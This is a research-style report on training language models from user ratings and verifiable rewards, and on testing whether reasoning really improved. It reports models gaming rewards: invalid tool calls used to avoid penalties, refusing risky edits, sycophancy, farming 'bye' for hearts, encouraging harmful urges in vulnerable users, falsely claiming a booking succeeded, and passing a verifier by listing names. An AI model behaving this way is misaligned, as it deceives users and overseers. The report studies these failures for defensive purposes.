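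Composer also learned to exploit two faults in the reward. First, Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Second, Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop and changed the reward.

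Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to detect than simulation does, because real users object when the work isn't done, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. They say this depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is itself in doubt. In the case of the questions, staff found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, which was separate from the reward. Both cases support Silver and Sutton's view that people can repair a reward as they go, at least when the fault shows up in something they already measure and they can replace the model within hours.

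### When ratings favor flattery

OpenAI had less success in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

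Adding predicted user ratings to the reward can encourage flattery even when the main reward penalizes it. Suppose flattery lowers the main reward by 0.2 and raises the predicted rating by 0.5. If ratings have 10% of the total weight, flattery changes the total reward by −0.18 + 0.05 = −0.13, so training discourages it. At 40%, the change is −0.12 + 0.20 = +0.08, so training encourages it. The effect reverses at about 29%, solely because of the change in weight.

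Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. On Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about a day.

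The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on users' reactions. A model that pleases people by flattering them will do well on both. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It is still uncertain how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the company changed several things at once and says the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed.

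### What hearts and thumbs measure

Meta published a more controlled experiment the same year. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would mark a response from Meta's assistant with a heart. They chose hearts because there were enough of them, their meaning was clear, and they went with staying. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. (This doesn't show that hearts, or the responses that earn them, make people stay. Cheerful users may do more of both.)

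The researchers combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, and varied its weight:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

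Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The other 99,872 messages provide little information about preferences, because users may not react whether or not they like a message. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses the general problem by separating what a user prefers from whether the user reacts. Suppose half of all users like a factual answer and 40% of those copy it, while 90% like a comforting reply and only 5% of those copy it. The copy rates are 20% and 4.5%, so the less popular response is copied far more often. Dividing each rate by the chance that a satisfied user copies the response recovers the shares who like it, 50% and 90%, but developers have to estimate that chance.

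Another Meta team trained 15 successive versions of a model for its chat characters and compared new versions in week-long A/B tests. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report that seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12, whose responses beat its predecessor's 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user conversations. This was the highest win rate of any version, but one measure of real engagement fell by 2.9% and another barely changed. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored version 12 higher than its predecessor only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats such a gap as a warning and tries to keep the win rate below 65%.

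The team also decided against using predicted thumbs-up ratings directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to rate the final answer and leave clarifying questions unrated, so the predictor favored long answers over questions. They often gave a thumbs-up while saying thanks or good night, which favored flattery. The predictor's scores also reflected the topic of the conversation and the user's earlier mood, neither of which depends on the latest response. The team uses these predictions only to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning, and relies mainly on trained annotators.

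Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 60.8% of the live-chat comparisons in the September batch, but on only 50% to 51% of those in the next three batches, which is no better than chance. Adding each new batch to the training data restored its accuracy. This is direct evidence that a fixed reward model can lose accuracy in use, though the conversations may have changed more than people's tastes did.

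Engagement is a weak measure of reasoning quality. Version 7 scored 50.5% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model of the same size that Nie and colleagues use as a baseline. Live traffic did not cause the lower score, because version 7 preceded the public launch, but a reward for engaging conversation would not have prevented it.

### Harm to a small group of users

Averages can also hide harm to a minority of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drug use, and some of them approved of responses that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users approved of such responses, the model learned to recognize them from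 hints in their background and encouraged the harmful urge, while giving everyone else sound advice.

In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A reward based on the booking system's records would have caught this, which is a strong practical reason to base rewards on measured outcomes rather than ratings.

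The usual safeguards helped only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and language models played the users. The experiment therefore shows that such a reward can teach harmful behavior, but doesn't measure how often this happens in real products.

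### Using corrections instead of ratings

A user who rewrites a bad suggestion provides far more information than one who rejects it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected such rewrites from programmers at Tencent Cloud. When the model suggests code, the system records the text before and after the insertion point, then waits until the programmer moves elsewhere or changes that surrounding text. The code now between the two becomes the training target, after another language model trims it to the part the programmer needed at the time. In live use, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

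Dong and colleagues treat the final code as the correct answer because the programmer is responsible for it. But programmers leave bugs in their code, and a model that learns from it learns the bugs too. The method continually provides new data, but the model still imitates people, so the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe still applies.

Corrections are harder to use in ordinary conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback implied by users' follow-up messages in two large collections of chats. Training on the content of this feedback helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports better results from self-distillation on such messages, which improved scores on standard tests of instruction following without reducing performance elsewhere.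 *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) also avoids numerical rewards, on the grounds that real use rarely supplies them. Its method extracts lessons from text the environment returns, such as error messages, and trains them into the model.

### Learning after release without retraining

An agent can also learn while it works by keeping notes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared this with updating the model's parameters. The researchers gave a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters 109 tasks across four environments, including one software project and one database, with a series of related tasks in each. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier ones.

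With no learning, the model succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. Keeping records of past attempts and their results in the context raised this to 49.4%, and adding GRPO updates raised it to 51.6%. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore required no change to the parameters. With the records, the model looked things up less, apparently because it reused what it had learned about the environment, but it also often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its work. GRPO updates helped restore both steps while keeping lookups low.

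*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a similar result for agents with an external memory of outcomes and corrections. With this memory, one model succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version with a fixed document collection. The memory also let the agents solve 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed.

These results favor the view that much on-the-job learning can happen in context, but they do not remove Patel's objection. Mirtaheri and colleagues let the model make 16 parallel attempts at each task, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and a grader reported the result. Real work seldom allows this. *CLaaS* (2026) is closer to real conditions because it updates a model from single attempts collected during ordinary use. However, *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that retraining after every session is too expensive and that fine-tuning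 on a few recent conversations erodes a model's general abilities.

### Choosing a signal, a delay and safeguards

Signals that arrive quickly tend to measure first impressions, while signals closer to what people want arrive late and have many causes.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts a suggestion | Almost at once | Faults that appear later |
| The user gives a heart or thumbs-up | Within the conversation, if at all | Everyone who does not react, and errors the user cannot see |
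| The code the user finally keeps | When the user moves on | Bugs the user also overlooks |
| The user is still active in the second week | 8 to 14 days | Which response, if any, was the reason |
| A health or exam result | Weeks to years | Side effects that nobody measures |

Delay matters more when the model changes often. If a developer releases a version every five hours, a result that arrives in the second week concerns a model that is roughly 40 to 70 versions old. That result is of little use for the next update, but it can still show whether the fast signal is a good guide. It makes sense to train on the fast signal and check every few weeks that versions with a higher reward also do better on the slow one. If they don't, the developer needs to replace the fast signal or give it less weight.

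User ratings are safer as a small part of the reward than as the main part. Han and colleagues suggest also counting hearts only for responses that already have a high helpfulness score, so that the model can't make up for an unhelpful answer by being charming. Developers should also score every attempt, including those that end in an error, because otherwise the policy will learn to produce whatever they discard. It helps to track how often the model declines, asks a question or ends the conversation, since each is an easy way to avoid a low score.

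Before release, developers need at least one check that doesn't rely on users' approval. Suppose a manipulative response raises approval from 30% to 90% among 2% of users and doesn't affect approval among the rest. Average approval rises by 1.2 percentage points, so the harm would look like an improvement in an A/B test. Developers can look for manipulation by testing the model on prompts written to sound like vulnerable users, and by comparing its responses with records of its actions. They should also release each version to a small group first and keep the previous version ready to restore.

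User ratings can reward correct reasoning only if users can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A programmer soon finds out if code fails to run, but someone who asks for a proof or a diagnosis may be just as pleased with a wrong answer stated confidently. In those cases ratings can help with clarity and tone, but the reward for correctness has to come from a verifier, an expert or the eventual outcome.

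## Testing whether reasoning improved or only the score

Training usually raises the score on the kind of task it rewards. The score may rise because the model can now solve problems that were beyond it. It may also rise because the model solves familiar problems more consistently, finishes more answers within the length limit, or exploits something the verifier overlooks. Distinguishing these causes requires further tests.

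### One attempt and many

Most reported scores are pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt is right. The more general pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If independent attempts at a problem each succeed with probability $p$, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the easier one in 40% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

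| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training more than doubles pass@1, the measure that matters to a user who asks once. With ten attempts the base model is ahead, because it still solves the harder problem now and then. A large $k$ therefore better indicates which problems a model can solve at all. That ability is useful only if something, such as a set of program tests, can identify the correct attempt.

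Researchers usually make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ right ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include a right one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With one right answer in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that many attempts (a large $k$) can also produce right answers by luck when there are few possible answers. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems with 256 guesses per problem. Repeated failure is not conclusive either, because a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%.

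### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the pattern of the two-problem example in real models. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

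Luck does not seem to explain this. The pattern was the same for code, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by accident. For grade-school mathematics, the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems.

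Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely and adds no new kinds of reasoning. The choice of algorithm made little difference, and for all six they tried, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces did better than its base model at every $k$.

A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got right only after training. The base model solved each one within 64 attempts, and a single sampled attempt was right 23.5% of the time.

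Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) reply that pass@k counts the base model's lucky guesses as successes when it checks only the final answer. They argue that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and makes such guesses less common, so a fair count should include only attempts whose reasoning is also right. But *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that large gains on this stricter measure can come from the prompt format, appearing when the format kept the model from thinking at length. In a run of only 100 steps, where the model could think for up to 16,000 tokens both before and after training, training raised pass@1 by 7.2 points but changed pass@256 on the harder problems by no more than 0.4.

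### Finishing before the limit

Every test also has a token limit, and an unfinished answer scores zero however good the reasoning. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the versions from which their reinforcement learning began. All of these already wrote long reasoning. Accuracy on a single attempt is the product of two rates:

$$\text{pass@}1 = \text{share of answers finished} \times \text{accuracy of finished answers}$$

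Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. Of the 19.5-point gain, 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5 points come from finishing more answers, and 0.60 × 0.05 = 3 points come from getting more of the finished answers right.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the changes that Yang measured. Much of this gain disappears if the untrained models get a higher token limit. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 0.68 and the untrained models scored 0.44, but the untrained models reached 0.80 with 64,000 tokens. Where the untrained models already finished nearly all their answers, the trained models gained mostly by being correct more often.

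Yang also counted the problems that each model solved and the other got wrong in eight finished attempts. The trained model's count exceeded the untrained model's by at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that seemed to need the trained model, only 3.5% still did after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. Eight attempts are few, however. Testing on problems that the untrained model already solves also sometimes leaves little room for new ones, so Yang repeated the count on 671 unfiltered physics problems, where the gain was also small.

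### Reaching new problems

Group-based training learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to change that in three steps:

1. Attempt each problem up to 256 times and note how long the first success takes.
2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems. Ten are problems it solves only after roughly 32 attempts, and ten are just beyond its reach at 256.
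3. Train with GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that nearly every attempt fails.

They repeated the cycle three times with each of five models. Average pass@256 on two AIME competitions and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The 60 or so teacher solutions are fewer than distillation normally uses, but they still contain outside information. The result therefore shows that teaching combined with reward can extend the range of problems a model solves, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation does so.

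*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for reward alone. It uses invented notations for four algebraic systems, so the models could not have seen the problems before. In one system, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and each element is a step forward or back. Forward "ad" means +3 and back "ef" means −33, so their sum is −30, written as back "ec". The models trained only on single operations like this one and were then tested on problems with two to five operations.

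Before training, the models had failed some of the longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%. The explanation is that success rates multiply across steps. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all five right $0.3^5 = 0.24\%$ of the time. Training that raises the rate to 70% per step raises this to $0.7^5 = 17\%$, even if it never rewards a five-step problem.

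A base model with a 0.24% success rate on a problem can solve it, but rarely. It would fail 128 attempts in a row 73% of the time, but would probably succeed at least once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the rate to 17%, Yue and colleagues would say that it made an existing solution more likely, while Wang and colleagues would call the result a new ability because the original rate was too low to rely on. Both descriptions are correct in this case. They conflict only for problems that a base model could not solve in any feasible number of attempts.

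The results also differ because the conditions differed. Qwen and Llama models were trained on a great deal of ordinary mathematics, so they can already solve most benchmark problems sometimes. The invented algebra left far more room for improvement. Training also needs some success to reward, which simpler steps or a teacher can provide when the full problem is too hard. Even then, improving one ability can weaken another, and the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

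Longer training may also improve reasoning, but the evidence is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that sustained training can add a modest amount of reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning abilities. But these features could also make old solutions more reliable, so they do not show that the model solves new problems. ProRL v2, a model known for prolonged training, scored higher on Yang's physics problems at its own token limit only because it finished its answers more often.

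### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

If reinforcement learning only strengthened what a base model already prefers, it should be possible to imitate the effect without training. One method, power sampling, draws responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so the likelier of two responses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would appear 84% of the time. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and a version trained with GRPO. Power sampling recovered 18% of the gain from training on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. It also produced more repetitive and unfinished answers, so its failure to match training may partly reflect the sampling method and the limit of 8,192 tokens.

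The other method combines the two models. At each position, a program finds the token to which each model assigns the highest probability, given the text so far. If the two tokens differ, the program uses the trained model's token. Otherwise, it samples the next token from the base model. The program used the trained model's token at only about 4% of positions.

On 120 AIME problems, the base model was right in 10.0% of attempts, the trained model in 19.3% and the combination in 18.4%, so the combination recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain. On MATH-500, the method recovered at least 86% of the gain for each of three model pairs.

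Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did, raised its score to 13.2%, which accounts for 35% of the gain. Most of the rest depended on which tokens were chosen later. When the program used the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the score to 4.5%, although the trained model often uses that word. The borrowed tokens in successful answers were mostly ordinary content words, with only a small share of words such as "Wait".

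A combined answer averages 6,217 tokens, and about 250 of them (4%) come from the trained model. Each of these affects the tokens after it, so a few choices can change an entire solution. The 4% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the reasoning training changed. The combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's and almost as long as the trained model's.

With more attempts, the combination overtook both models:

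| System | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

These figures come from a separate, larger run. The base and trained models solve about the same share of problems at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the trained model's pass@256 clearly understates the value of its choices, because inserting them into more varied text solves more problems. Choosing at random between the two models for each whole answer did not have this effect, and solved 61.5% of the problems at 256 attempts.

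This is not evidence that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never produce. The combination's lead over the trained model has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, and its lead over the base model could be zero. The combination runs both models at every step, so a comparison at equal compute would give the trained model about twice as many attempts. The trained model's score rose by 4.3 points when its attempts doubled from 128 to 256, so another doubling might close much of the 6.1-point gap.

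### Passing without finding the rule

More attempts do not help if the verifier accepts the wrong kind of answer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a rule that explains the difference. The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks the directions, so it accepted the answers of some models that only listed the eastbound trains by name.

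The test restates the puzzle in a logically equivalent form. It renames every train and car but keeps the colors and other properties the same, so a real rule still works but a list of names fails. In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The program renames the trains t1 and t2 and checks the model's original output against both versions.

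| Model's output | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| train0 goes east and train1 goes west | Passes | Fails |
| A train goes east if it has no blue car | Passes | Passes |

Restating a task catches answers that depend on irrelevant labels, but it does not show that the model has found the intended rule. The third output, added here to Helff and colleagues' example, illustrates this limit. Two trains are not enough to tell whether the rule requires a red car or only the absence of a blue one, and renaming them adds no information. A third train with a green car would distinguish the two rules.

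GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never listed names in this way. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, an open model trained with RLVR, did so repeatedly, although they did better on the benchmark overall. There were 458 cases in the ten hardest puzzle levels and 40 in the ten easiest. GPT-5-mini did it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers contained a list that looked like a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1".

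These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with the same method and different verifiers. With the ordinary verifier, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles diverged midway through training, and the gap kept growing. With a verifier that used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the reward caused the behavior, at least for this kind of puzzle. Developers can therefore also use the same test to repair a verifier, as long as they set aside other restatements for evaluation.

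### Proofs of open problems

The open models in these studies are small, mostly under 10 billion parameters. Much larger systems have since proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on November 20, 2026. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, discussed earlier, came from an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it over 88 hours.

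No published solution existed for these systems to memorize, and Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. The results therefore rule out the idea that language models can only repeat solutions from their training text. Before November, one could also reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem.

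The proofs do not refute Yue and colleagues, who compared trained models with their own base models. Greater reliability may be enough to produce new theorems. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the argument in 0.004% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 37%. A proof checker also makes rare successes usable. If one attempt in 2,000 at a lemma works, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a valid proof. These are only illustrations, since real agents share ideas and repair failed steps. But they show how improvements that look modest in a pass@k study could matter a great deal in a long search.

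People contributed as well. Alpöge's account, as summarized in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), says he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. In his announcement, quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026), he says he found the proof "working with Claude". OpenAI acknowledges that for some of an earlier set of research problems, people chose the best of a few attempts to present. Such results measure what people, models and checkers can do together, not a model's pass@1.

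Much less is public about how the companies trained these systems. The best first-hand information concerns a predecessor, the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, its developers used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal proof tools. One of them, Sheryl Hsu, told Scientific American that reasoning models had previously been very good at tasks with easily checked answers, and that proofs are harder to evaluate. Assuming that the companies trained the systems of autumn 2026 the same way would be a guess. Outsiders also cannot sample from the base versions of these systems, so they cannot tell how much of the success came from reinforcement learning rather than better pretraining, a larger search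 or human guidance.

### Work that is hard to score

The Riemann proof also shows that an argument can pass a formal check and still lack qualities that can't be checked that way, such as readability. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Lean confirmed the proof is valid, but Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". However, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked that earlier AI proof by October, unlike other recent ones.

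Gains carry over to related subjects that a program can also check. Most of the models in Yang's comparison trained on mathematics with little or no physics. Where the untrained models already finished nearly all their answers, greater reliability added about 3 points on physics and about 8 on competition mathematics. The two figures come from slightly different calculations, so they give only a rough idea of how much of the gain is lost in transfer.

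There is less evidence on work that is harder to score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluator METR (2026) tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On largely software tasks, time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and METR finds that they are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

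A model can improve on open-ended tasks even as the gap between its scores on checkable and open-ended tasks grows. If its score rises from 40 to 90 on checkable tasks and from 30 to 50 on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 10 points to 40. Improvement on open-ended tasks also does not prove that training on checkable ones helped, because successive models differ in pretraining and size, and developers now reward open-ended work directly with rubrics and other judges. To measure the effect of training on checkable tasks, developers would need to train two copies of the same model, one with those tasks and one without, and have people grade both on the same open-ended work.

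Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including research that improves AI. That is plausible for the testable parts of this research, such as making a program faster. It is harder to specify a reward for choosing a worthwhile question or judging whether a result means anything, and the proofs provide little evidence about either.

### Tests to run, in order

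Someone judging a trained model can start with cheap tests that might explain the whole gain, and leave those that need experts until last.

1. Give the trained model and its starting version the same problems, verifier and token limit, with a prompt format that suits each. Count unfinished answers separately, then raise the limit until both models finish nearly everything.

2. Repeat the comparison on problems written after the training data, or generated for the purpose, and run it several times. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same base model scored anywhere from 8.2% to 10.3% on the same 120 problems.

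3. Try cheap substitutes for training. Make the starting model open its answers as the trained one does, and if possible train a copy on random rewards. If either recovers most of the gain, correct rewards probably taught the model little.

4. Restate the tasks by changing names, numbers or the order of the options, and check that the answers change only where they should. For code, add tests that played no part in the reward.

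5. Plot pass@k from one attempt to at least 256, and list the problems gained and lost. Make fresh attempts at any problem that only one model solves, and read the successful solutions.

6. Combine steps that the model can already do into longer problems, and test neighboring subjects that the training left out. Retest old skills at the same time, because the average can hide losses.

7. Give both models open-ended work and have experts grade it without knowing which model wrote what. Use criteria that the training reward did not use, and where possible follow up on what happened when people acted on the answers.
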